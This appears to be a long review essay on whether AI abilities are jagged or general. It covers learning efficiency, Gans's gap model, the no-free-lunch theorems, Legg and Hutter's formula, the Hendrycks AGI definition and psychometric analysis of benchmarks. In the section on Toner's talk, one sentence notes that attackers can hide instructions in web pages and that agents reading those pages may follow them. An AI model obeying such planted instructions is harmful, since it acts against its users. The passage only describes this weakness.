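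The comparison is persuasive because reaching a high standard so quickly is a sign of talent, while the first student's results could come from talent or from practice. It doesn't show that long practice makes anyone narrow, since we would have no reason to expect the second student to be a worse programmer after another 9,900 hours. Applied to models, this means that a high score is weaker evidence of wider ability when more training on similar problems went into it, but it doesn't show how much wider ability the model has.

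Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever said only that some people have "it", and that he had known such a student as an undergraduate. Patel also suggested that pretraining might already give the model something like 10,000 hours of practice, because the relevant material is somewhere in the data. Sutskever doubted that pretraining has any human equivalent. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows much less, but Sutskever thought the fifteen-year-old knows it more deeply and wouldn't make the mistakes models make.

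People may learn some skills from little data because evolution built in the relevant knowledge. Sutskever finds this plausible for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, and it might explain how a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. It is less plausible for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have built in. Since people also learn these from little data, Sutskever infers that they have a better general method of learning as well as inherited knowledge.

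That inference is reasonable, although evolution could also have given people abilities that they reuse for mathematics, such as language or a sense of space. Sutskever's criticism is limited to current methods. He believes machines could learn this well too, and says he has ideas about how, which he won't discuss in public.

It also leads Sutskever to the unusual position that a human being is not an AGI, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by continuing to learn. He would rather aim for something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who can go and become a doctor or a programmer. By this standard, a model that already knew both professions but couldn't pick up a third would lack the important ability, which is learning.

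### What a good score fails to predict

Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. One of her examples is a word problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190 whatever the kiwis' size, but the models the researchers tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this one.

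Mitchell gives several reasons why scores mislead. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that the earlier ones were in that data. A network for classifying skin lesions, described in 2018, was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in the training pictures of malignant lesions. Tests such as the bar exam were also designed for people, who haven't memorised large parts of the internet.

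These cases show convincingly that some scores overstated the specific abilities they were taken to measure. But the systems are now old, and Mitchell's general statement goes too far for broad averages, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The statement is more plausible for small differences between tasks, such as whether a problem mentions the size of Oliver's kiwis.

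### Sources of unevenness outside the model

Even a model with one broad ability might be much more useful in some jobs than in others. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, listed several reasons to expect AI to stay uneven. Some concern the model, and others mainly concern the setting in which people use it.

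The first reason is that some tasks are hard to verify. A program can score mathematics or code, but not business strategy, because the results may take years to appear. Toner also mentions planning a child's summer around camps of different lengths, reviews and friends' plans. This isn't intellectually demanding, but it is hard to score. This reason concerns the model, or at least how developers train it, and it is the only one that directly supports the skill-by-skill view.

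The second is context. A codebase is already text that a user can give to the model. Toner contrasts this with the job of a colleague who manages research grants, which involves several awkward university portals, partly outdated guidance documents, and knowing whom to ask for an exception and whether to phone or email them. Most of this difficulty comes from the work environment, because nobody has written the information down. But the model's limitations are also part of the problem, since a new employee would pick up the information over several months, while a model that can't learn on the job would still lack it at the end of the year.

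Toner also points out that some settings contain adversaries. Scientists who use AI in their own research are not trying to trick it, but a customer-service agent on the open web will meet people who are, and a military system faces an enemy that wants it to fail. For example, attackers can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them. How much this weakness in the model matters depends on whether anyone is trying to exploit it, so the same model could be excellent in a laboratory and unusable at a bank.

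Toner's last group of reasons covers physical work and relationships. Event planners do much of their work on a computer, but do it better if they can walk through the venue. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds and modifies his own equipment. An experienced colleague could advise him by video call, and many definitions of AGI would count that advice as a "cognitive" task. But the advice would draw on decades of handling apparatus. A chatbot can get on well with one person by text, but Toner thinks AI will take longer to manage a video call full of people with conflicting interests as well as an experienced executive does.

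If a very capable person with only the model's access would also fail at the grant portals or in the chemistry laboratory, the model's failure there is little evidence of whether its abilities are separate or shared. By this test, much of what Toner describes would still be a reason for uneven usefulness, but not evidence of narrow intelligence.

Toner says that AI could remain jagged and still cause great disruption in the near future, and eventually surpass people at most or all things. She is concerned with the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them, which she thinks people neglect when they extend a trend line and consider only where it ends.

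### A model of gaps

The economist Joshua Gans has worked out mathematically how a system could keep improving and stay uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number, and these numbers vary randomly along the line, following Brownian motion. For two tasks a distance d apart, the difference between the answers is random, with a mean of zero and a variance of d. The answers therefore tend to be similar for nearby tasks and can differ greatly for distant ones.

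The AI knows the exact answer at certain points scattered along the line. For a task x between two known points a and b, its best guess is to draw a straight line between the two known answers and read off the value at x. The expected squared error of that guess is

(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

This is zero at the known points and largest midway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. Its average over the gap is a sixth of the length.

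Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose pylons are alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. The average gap is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the average gap around a walker is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users of an AI model likewise meet its large gaps more often than a simple count would suggest. Applying the error formula to the bridge shows the effect of doubling the density of known points by halving every gap.

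| | Original density | Doubled density |
|---|---|---|
| Gap lengths | 2 and 8 | 1 and 4 |
| Error midway across the short gap | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Error midway across the long gap | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Average error over all tasks | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Long-gap error divided by short-gap error | 4 | 4 |

Every error halves, but the largest errors are still four times as large as those at the corresponding places in the short gaps. Gans gets the same result when the points fall at random with an average density λ. The average error is then 1/(3λ), so doubling the density halves it, but the variation in gap length relative to the average gap length stays the same.

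With random points, the improvement is also patchy. When the density doubles, a gap of average length has about a 37% chance of receiving no new point, and the errors inside it don't change. A new model can therefore be twice as good on average and still fail on the same question as the old one.

The same relative unevenness can matter less at a larger scale. Suppose a user can tolerate an error of up to 1. On the original bridge, the error exceeds that limit for about 57% of tasks. After the doubling, it exceeds the limit for none, so this user would no longer notice the unevenness. With random points, a few long gaps would always remain, though they would become rarer.

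Developers can also choose where to add points. If they find the long gaps and put one new point in the middle of each, the average error on the bridge falls from 1.13 to 0.60, almost as far as it falls when they double the number of points everywhere. Gans calls this improving the regularity of coverage. Developers do something similar when they find that a model is bad at spreadsheets and hire bankers. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on specific goals may increase jaggedness, but it could just as well reduce it if developers choose the weakest fields as their goals.

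The most important assumption is that the truth follows a random path. Such a path has no general rule to discover, so once the AI knows the answers at both ends of a gap, knowledge from elsewhere on the line cannot improve its guess inside the gap. If the correct answers instead followed a simple curve, a system that worked out the curve from a few points could answer every question on the line. Gans chose the random path to make the mathematics tractable, not because the world is like that. The model therefore shows what would follow if knowledge helped only with neighbouring tasks. The two sides disagree about whether it helps more widely.

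### Putting everything in distribution

Models' poor generalisation may not matter if developers can keep filling the gaps. Steve Newman asks in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (Second Thoughts, 2025) whether superhuman breadth of knowledge could make up for needing so many examples to learn anything new, and how far developers can get by putting an enormous number of things in the training distribution.

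Recombining what they have learned might take language models very far. In an interview excerpted in *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, Howard compares a language model to a curve fitted to data, which goes off in wild directions outside the region the data cover. He thinks models cannot do well outside their distribution. But he also thinks people would be surprised by how much a system can create just by recombining things from the whole body of human knowledge. Models that never left their distribution could still solve problems that no one has solved.

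Adding skills one at a time is also more economical than it looks. Patel estimates that models learn from examples during training about a millionth as efficiently as humans do, but gives the optimists' answer that developers pay for this training once and spread the cost over billions of uses. Ng expects piecemeal improvement, together with the limited generalisation that models do show, to keep progress rapid.

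According to Patel, the laboratories have a more ambitious hope, that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce a general skill at solving problems, including the ability to learn new things within a single session. If that happens, coverage will have led to generality instead of substituting for it. Patel calls this an open empirical question, and the way to answer it is to measure transfer. Even if the laboratories' hope fails, Newman's question is still interesting, because coverage alone could be enough for many purposes.

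In practice, nobody could tell full coverage from generality in work where the same kinds of task recur for many customers, developers can build realistic practice for them, and the work changes more slowly than developers can train new models. Tax returns in a large country are a good example. The rules change every year, but the government publishes the changes, millions of people need the same help, and a program can check much of the result. A customer has no reason to care whether the model worked out the new rules itself or its developer trained it on them beforehand.

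Forethought distinguishes between trained networks, which generalise badly, and learning algorithms, which generalise well. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, for example, but DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm mastered both games. The system that learns new professions may therefore be the developer, including its staff, contractors and training algorithms, while each model it releases is only a snapshot of what it has learned so far. A customer who always has the latest model might never encounter a gap in its skills.

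The limits of adding skills one at a time are easier to see when a task is specific to one place. Patel describes a biologist who had to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher who was at dinner with the biologist said that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel agrees, but thinks it wouldn't be worth building one training pipeline for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides and then another for the next small task. The biologist can learn the difference from a colleague's explanation.

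Small gaps in training add up over a working day. Patel estimates that a person does a hundred things a day that need judgement or skills learned on the job. If training covered 99% of them, the model would face about one unfamiliar task every day. At 99.9%, it would face about one every two working weeks. The model might seem completely general if a human colleague took over those tasks, but working alone it would need to handle them or at least notice them. Mitchell makes a related objection to forecasts based on task scores, because a job also requires seeing how the tasks affect one another and adapting when they change.

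Some experience can't be collected in advance. A candidate can't run the same election a thousand times to find out which decision won it, and a company's founder may wait years to learn whether an early choice was right. A model could still do well at running campaigns or companies if skills from other work carried over, but developers couldn't achieve this just by training it on one skill at a time.

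New knowledge is the last difficult case, and it matters even in AI research, where developers have more data and better access than anywhere else. Models learned about the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. A newly invented method has no such literature, though human researchers can learn it from a handful of papers. Forethought therefore expects that an AI could match human researchers on the methods it inherited but fall behind them on methods it had invented itself. The AI could generate tutorials and examples for the next model to train on. Forethought thinks this would work, though having to do it would slow progress.

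## The view that general intelligence is not a coherent target

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argues that the phrase means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to people themselves. He therefore rejects the assumption, shared by both views described so far, that people are the standard example of general intelligence. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris in which he called "AGI" a misnomer for the same reason. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask whether language models can become as general as people.

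### The argument that nobody is general

The fullest statement of this view comes from Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. LeCun is one of the paper's four authors. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. A truly general intelligence could do, or learn to do, any task at all.
2. People can't. Evolution fitted them for tasks that mattered to their survival, and they are poor at most others.
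3. No machine could either, because finite energy spread over an infinite number of tasks leaves almost nothing for each.
4. Definitions that cover only human abilities or paid work may describe something useful, but they don't describe generality.
5. Researchers should therefore build systems that quickly learn to specialise in whatever matters.

Their main evidence about people comes from chess. LeCun says people are bad at it because choosing a move means searching a huge tree of possible continuations, and human memory is too small for that. Goldfeder and colleagues add that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best player ever, is only good by human standards, since it is no longer hard to write a program that plays much better.

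This shows that the limit on how well people can play chess is low, but not that their intelligence is narrow. Carlsen mastered a game that humans did not evolve to play. Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues also mention, is a better example of a task outside the human range, although some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues.

The argument depends most on the words "any task at all", which is rarely what people mean when they call humans general. A general store stocks a wide range of goods, but it doesn't have to stock everything. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this objection and reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. They say the belief in human generality has led researchers to aim at copying humans, which is too limited a goal. That is a fair complaint about some definitions of AGI, but it could equally be a reason to define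 generality better.

The step about finite energy assumes that a system has to learn each task separately. If learning algebra also helps with physics, the effort spent on algebra isn't lost to physics. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but say it can also hurt performance when they compete for the same capacity. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an example of what concentrating on one task can achieve, and conclude that the same AI shouldn't both fold our proteins and do our laundry.

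They allow an exception for a system that specialises internally, for instance by sending each query to a different part of its network, as some large models do. In doing so they concede a lot, because a single system could then both predict protein structures and fold laundry, and its internal organisation would not make its range any narrower.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as a replacement for AGI. A system would qualify if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills rather than by which skills it already has. They say their proposal is closest to François Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency, except that they refuse to call the result general.

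They want a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They think OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, is not possible to assess because the list of work to test keeps growing.

It's good that their proposal makes learning central, since a table of current scores doesn't measure it. But it has much the same problem as OpenAI's definition. A system might learn a card game in ten minutes and never learn to calm an angry customer, so its overall speed of learning depends on which tasks the testers include and how they weight them. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the non-human tasks to those with "utility", but leave others to define it. Their other requirement, the ability to surpass humans at *any* human task, is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI. It is hard to see how a system could meet it without being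 general in the ordinary sense.

The paper also argues that language models are a poor route to this goal, because they produce text one piece at a time and their errors accumulate. If each step goes wrong with probability e, the chance of getting through n steps without an error is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With one error per thousand steps, a model would have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly and less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. A coding agent can correct many of its errors by testing its program. AI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes proof, which would hardly have been possible if every error had ruined the work.

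### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that all algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. They cite a 1997 paper by David Wolpert and William Macready, who proved it for search, where an algorithm looks for the best of many options. Wolpert had already proved a version for learning from examples.

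*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the learning version with breakfast. Every morning, someone guesses whether that day's bowl of oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only what the earlier bowls were like. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories. The table shows how many wrong guesses each of three rules makes in each history. All three rules guess "tasty" on the first morning.

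| What happens | Always guess tasty | Guess the same as yesterday | Guess the opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Average** | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each of the 128 possible rules for guessing makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. So a rule that learns from experience does no better on average than one that ignores it.

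This is because the average counts every history equally. After two bad breakfasts, the histories NNT and NNN are equally likely, so the first two mornings give no information about the third. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that averaging this way amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

The result changes when the breakfasts follow a pattern. Suppose the same cook works all three mornings, and the bowls are equally likely to be all good or all bad. Guessing the same as yesterday now gives an average of 0.5 wrong guesses. Always guessing "tasty" still gives 1.5, and guessing the opposite of yesterday gives 2.5.

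Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that he never meant to claim that all problems are equally likely in the real world. He uses that assumption to show that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it is given. He also warns that it isn't enough for the world to have patterns, because the algorithm has to suit them. The breakfast example supports this, since one of the rules did worse when there was a regular cook.

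Sterkenburg and Grünwald think a weaker claim holds without the equal weighting. For any method that learns only from data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well, so no learner can be the best at everything. One learner could still do well at all the tasks people care about, provided those tasks have enough in common.

There is some evidence that problems in different fields share structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, show that real datasets are highly compressible, meaning that a short description can capture most of their structure, whereas almost all randomly generated datasets are not. They also took networks designed for recognising images and trained them on tables of unrelated data, such as airline delays, rearranged into the shape of pictures. The networks still learned to make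 good predictions. They think this is because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, which are common in many fields. They also point out that one type of network, the transformer, now does many tasks that used to need specialised programs.

These results answer the objection from the theorem, but they don't show that language models are general. One *method of learning* can work in many fields while each network it trains stays narrow, as with AlphaZero. So people who think developers add skills one at a time can accept these results too.

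### General or universal

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reports that Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. In his view, a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this.

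Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people mistakenly think their intelligence is general because they don't notice what they can't do.

Neither standard is much use for comparing real systems. With unlimited time, a program could try one possible solution after another until something worked, and it would seem to count as general by Hassabis's standard. The fraction of all possible problems a system can solve is too strict a standard, because almost all of them have no pattern, like a telephone directory with random numbers. People can learn such a directory only by memorising it, but that doesn't make their intelligence less general.

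Hassabis makes a better argument when he points out that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence about the range of tasks people have actually mastered. These inventions were the work of whole societies, and no single person could build a 747, so the argument overstates what one person can do. But individual engineers still had to learn things that no hunter-gatherer needed.

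### Legg and Hutter's formula

Universal intelligence has an exact definition. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

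- **π** is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward in each is at most 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
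- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its rewards.

The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so it can score well only by learning from the rewards. By this measure Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very low intelligence, because it does extremely well in one fairly complex environment but badly in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial program that remembers which action earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it, because that program benefits at least a little from patterns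 in a great many environments.

The formula doesn't refer to people or require language, eyesight or a human way of thinking. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

They also answer the no-free-lunch theorem by not weighting all environments equally. The same weights help answer the argument from finite energy. Because the weights add up to no more than 1, a finite number of the infinitely many environments accounts for 99% of the total weight. An agent could get nearly the maximum score without being good at everything, though that finite number might still be far too large for any real machine.

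One of the formula's two well-known defects is that nobody can calculate it, because no general procedure can find the shortest program that describes something. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "only asymptotically computable", which means that estimates approach the true value as computation increases, but one can never be sure they are close. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent in a large random sample of environments and using a measure of complexity that also counts running time.

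The other defect is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. One agent gets the full reward in the maze and nothing in the card game, and the other does the reverse. If the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the card game takes 5, the maze agent scores 1/8 and the card agent 1/32. In a language with built-in commands for shuffling and dealing, the card game might take 3 bits and the maze 5, which would reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter admitted that the choice of machine can change which agent is more intelligent. They expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple, but they had no complete solution.

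The formula's preference for simplicity is also open to question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of relating intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable, as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight. The formula also avoids a human yardstick partly by giving almost no weight to most of what humans want done. A hospital, for example, would presumably take an enormously long program to describe, so a system that ran one superbly would gain almost nothing on this scale.

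### A definition based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. To measure this, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory from more than a century of statistical work on human test scores. The paper derives ten abilities from it, worth ten points each, and counts a total of 100 as AGI.

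| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | 27 | 57 |

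The scores are now old, but the method still matters because it makes human-likeness part of generality. The list covers only abilities that people have. A model gets no more than ten points for knowledge, however many languages it speaks, and none for abilities that no human has. Some of the tests also measure typically human behavior. The speed score includes reaction time and how quickly the system can move a mouse pointer, and the hearing score includes humming or tapping along to a rhythm.

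The theory also has a less obvious bias, because psychologists found these abilities by studying how people's scores differ. If all adults are equally good at something, there are no differences to study, so a list based on human tests could leave out abilities that people take for granted and a machine might lack.

Hendrycks and colleagues also care whether a system gets its results through the underlying human abilities. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases where it uses a strength to make up for a weakness, such as putting a whole codebase into the prompt because the model can't form lasting memories, or searching a database because it can't reliably recall what it learned in training.

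A machine that could do any office job but reacted slowly, couldn't keep a beat, and remembered its clients by consulting its own files would probably score well below 100, although an employer might not mind. People also use files to remember things. Hendrycks and colleagues distrust such workarounds because they are inefficient and break down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. But if they do break down, testing the machine on those tasks would reveal the failure without requiring a human kind of memory.

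Under this definition, a jagged system can't count as AGI, however capable it is, because it must match humans across the whole profile of abilities (*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, 2026). The total score, like any average, can hide uneven abilities. Reynolds (2025) criticises this weakness in *From Checklists to Clusters*, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

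Their definition is a sensible test of whether a machine has reached human level in every main area of human thought. It is much less suitable for testing whether something unlike a human could be equally general, because it rules that out from the start.

### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality directly instead of intelligence. They think tests of intelligence usually make three assumptions: that a system should do well at many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that a real inner property called intelligence explains the results. They would keep only the first assumption.

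Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with three engineers who design robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that fails at polo. Another looks for a single quality of "athletic intelligence", which can't satisfy the conflicting demands of the three sports. The third improves average performance across all three and succeeds. The story shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without a theory of athletic intelligence, but it doesn't rule out such a quality, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the sports conflict.

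Their basic measure is the expected score on a task drawn at random from the relevant range. This requires no human profile, but somebody still has to choose the range. An average can also give the same score to a system that fails only at easy tasks and one that fails only at hard ones. They therefore add a second measure, based on earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, of how success changes with difficulty. A system counts as more general if its successes are concentrated within a narrow band of difficulty, ideally the easiest tasks, instead of scattered.

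The measure works well for comparing systems with the same total amount of success. Under the formula, a system that can do everything up to difficulty 4 is twice as general as one that can do half of all tasks up to difficulty 8. When the totals differ, the results can be strange. A system that can do everything up to difficulty 4 is only an eighth as general as one that can do everything up to difficulty 1, because its successes cover a wider range of difficulty. The measure therefore has to be read together with overall ability.

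How testers define difficulty also matters. Dhar and colleagues tie it to the resources needed to solve a task, but a task that takes a person a second may take a machine an hour. If testers measure difficulty by human effort, a non-human system's abilities will look scattered even if it can do everything that is easy for machines.

Their practical advice is sound. When testers draw tasks at random, the error in an estimate of average performance shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so going from 25 tasks to 100 halves it. Adding thousands of questions on the same few tasks is no substitute for adding tasks, because those questions give no information about the tasks left out.

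### What "comparably general" can mean

LeCun is right that no system is general without qualification, but people can still compare how general two systems are. Two systems are similarly general if they can handle about the same share of a large and varied pool of tasks, to the same standard and with the same opportunity to learn, even if they handle different tasks.

Suppose the pool contains 1,000 tasks, and a person and a model each have a week to prepare for any one of them. Each reaches the required standard on 600 tasks, so they are equally general, but only 350 of those tasks are the same, so their abilities are very different. If 590 were the same, the model would also have a fairly human-like profile.

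Someone has to choose the pool of tasks, and it is reasonable to fill it with things people want done. The definition then depends on human interests but not on human abilities. Predicting a protein's structure belongs in the pool, although no unaided person can do it well. Tapping along to music belongs there only if somebody wants a machine to do it. Testers shouldn't favor tasks that people or language models are known to be good at, and developers shouldn't see the tasks beforehand.

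Different pools and standards will give different results, much as different reference machines do for Legg and Hutter. Testers can deal with this by trying several. If a model covers about as much as a person under every reasonable choice, it makes sense to call it comparably general. If the result depends on the choice, neither the model nor the person is simply more general, and it is better to say which kinds of work each can do.

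Equal opportunity to learn is the hardest condition to make fair. A week is a reasonable time to give a person, but a model can read a whole library in that time and might still need far more examples than the person does.

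## Whether benchmark scores reflect one ability or many

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people more than a century ago, and researchers now apply psychologists' statistical methods to language models. Nearly all of these studies find one dominant dimension in the scores. It is less clear whether that dimension reflects an ability inside the models or results from developers improving many skills at once.

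### General intelligence in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on quite different mental tests were positively correlated, meaning that people who scored high on one test tended to score high on the others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, influenced scores on all the tests.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews what psychologists have learned since. One general dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. It predicts how people do in education and at work, as well as their health. Sets of tests that different psychologists built independently rank people almost identically on it.

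Krakauer points out that "g" can mean either a statistical summary of test scores or something in the mind or brain that causes them. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, illustrates the causal reading with a ruler measuring a table, where the table's length causes the number we read off. A test score might reflect intelligence in the same way, but we can calculate the summary even if no such cause exists.

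In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed a way that test scores could correlate without a single general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws equally on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, although no single ability affects every test. Language models' benchmark scores could correlate for a similar reason, since many benchmarks require a model to follow instructions, read a long question and do some arithmetic.

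### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis replaces a table of scores with a few weighted sums that capture as much of the variation as possible. Here are invented scores for four pupils on four tests.

| Pupil | Reading | Vocabulary | Algebra | Geometry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 47 | 49 | 35 | 37 | 42 |
| Ben | 51 | 45 | 63 | 57 | 54 |
| Cara | 57 | 63 | 69 | 75 | 66 |
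| Dev | 85 | 83 | 73 | 71 | 78 |

1. **Put the tests on one scale.** Subtract each test's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Every test here has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 14.9, so Dev's 85 in reading becomes +1.68. Each test now has a variance of 1, and the four together have a total variance of 4.
2. **Calculate the correlations.** Reading and vocabulary correlate at 0.95, and so do algebra and geometry. The correlations between a language test and a maths test are lower, at 0.63 to 0.67, but still positive.
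3. **Find the weights.** Look for the weighted sum of the four tests that varies most from pupil to pupil. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise one could always get more variance by using bigger weights. In this table the best weights are 0.5 for every test, so the first component ranks the pupils exactly as their averages do.
4. **Work out its share.** The first component has a variance of 3.26, which is 81% of the total of 4.
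5. **Repeat.** Find the weighted sum with the most variance among those that are uncorrelated with the first component. Its weights are 0.5 for the two language tests and −0.5 for the two maths tests, and it accounts for another 16%.

The second component measures whether a pupil is better at languages or maths, not how good the pupil is overall. Ana and Dev are together at the language end, although one is the weakest pupil and the other the strongest.

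Even random numbers produce a largest component, so researchers need a way to decide which components to keep. In parallel analysis, they generate random tables of the same size as the real one and keep only the components that are larger than chance would usually produce. Many studies use factor analysis, a related method for explaining only the variation that tests share. A general factor is a single dimension, found by component analysis or factor analysis, that accounts for much of the variation across many tests.

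A component's share also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 75% of the variance in scores for two tests, 63% for four and 51% for forty. The share can therefore be larger in a study of five benchmarks than in a study of forty, even if the benchmarks are no more closely related.

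### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Comparing language models is harder than comparing pupils, because few models have taken the same tests. Old benchmarks become too easy for new models, and people rarely run old models on new benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this problem by "stitching" benchmarks together. Epoch AI introduced it with 39 benchmarks and has since expanded it to 41.

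Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α measures how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

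Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a new one has a difficulty of 2, and both have a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 1 would score 73% on the old benchmark and 27% on the new one. We can use the scores of models tested on both to work out how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty. If a later model is tested only on the new benchmark and scores 73%, its capability must be 3, and we can predict that it would have scored 95% on the old one. In practice, all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes are estimated together. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

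Epoch AI's index rates models that have at least four benchmark scores, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The units are arbitrary. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, because the size of a step on either scale comes from the statistical model's assumptions. A ten-point rise needn't mean the same increase in real ability everywhere on the scale.

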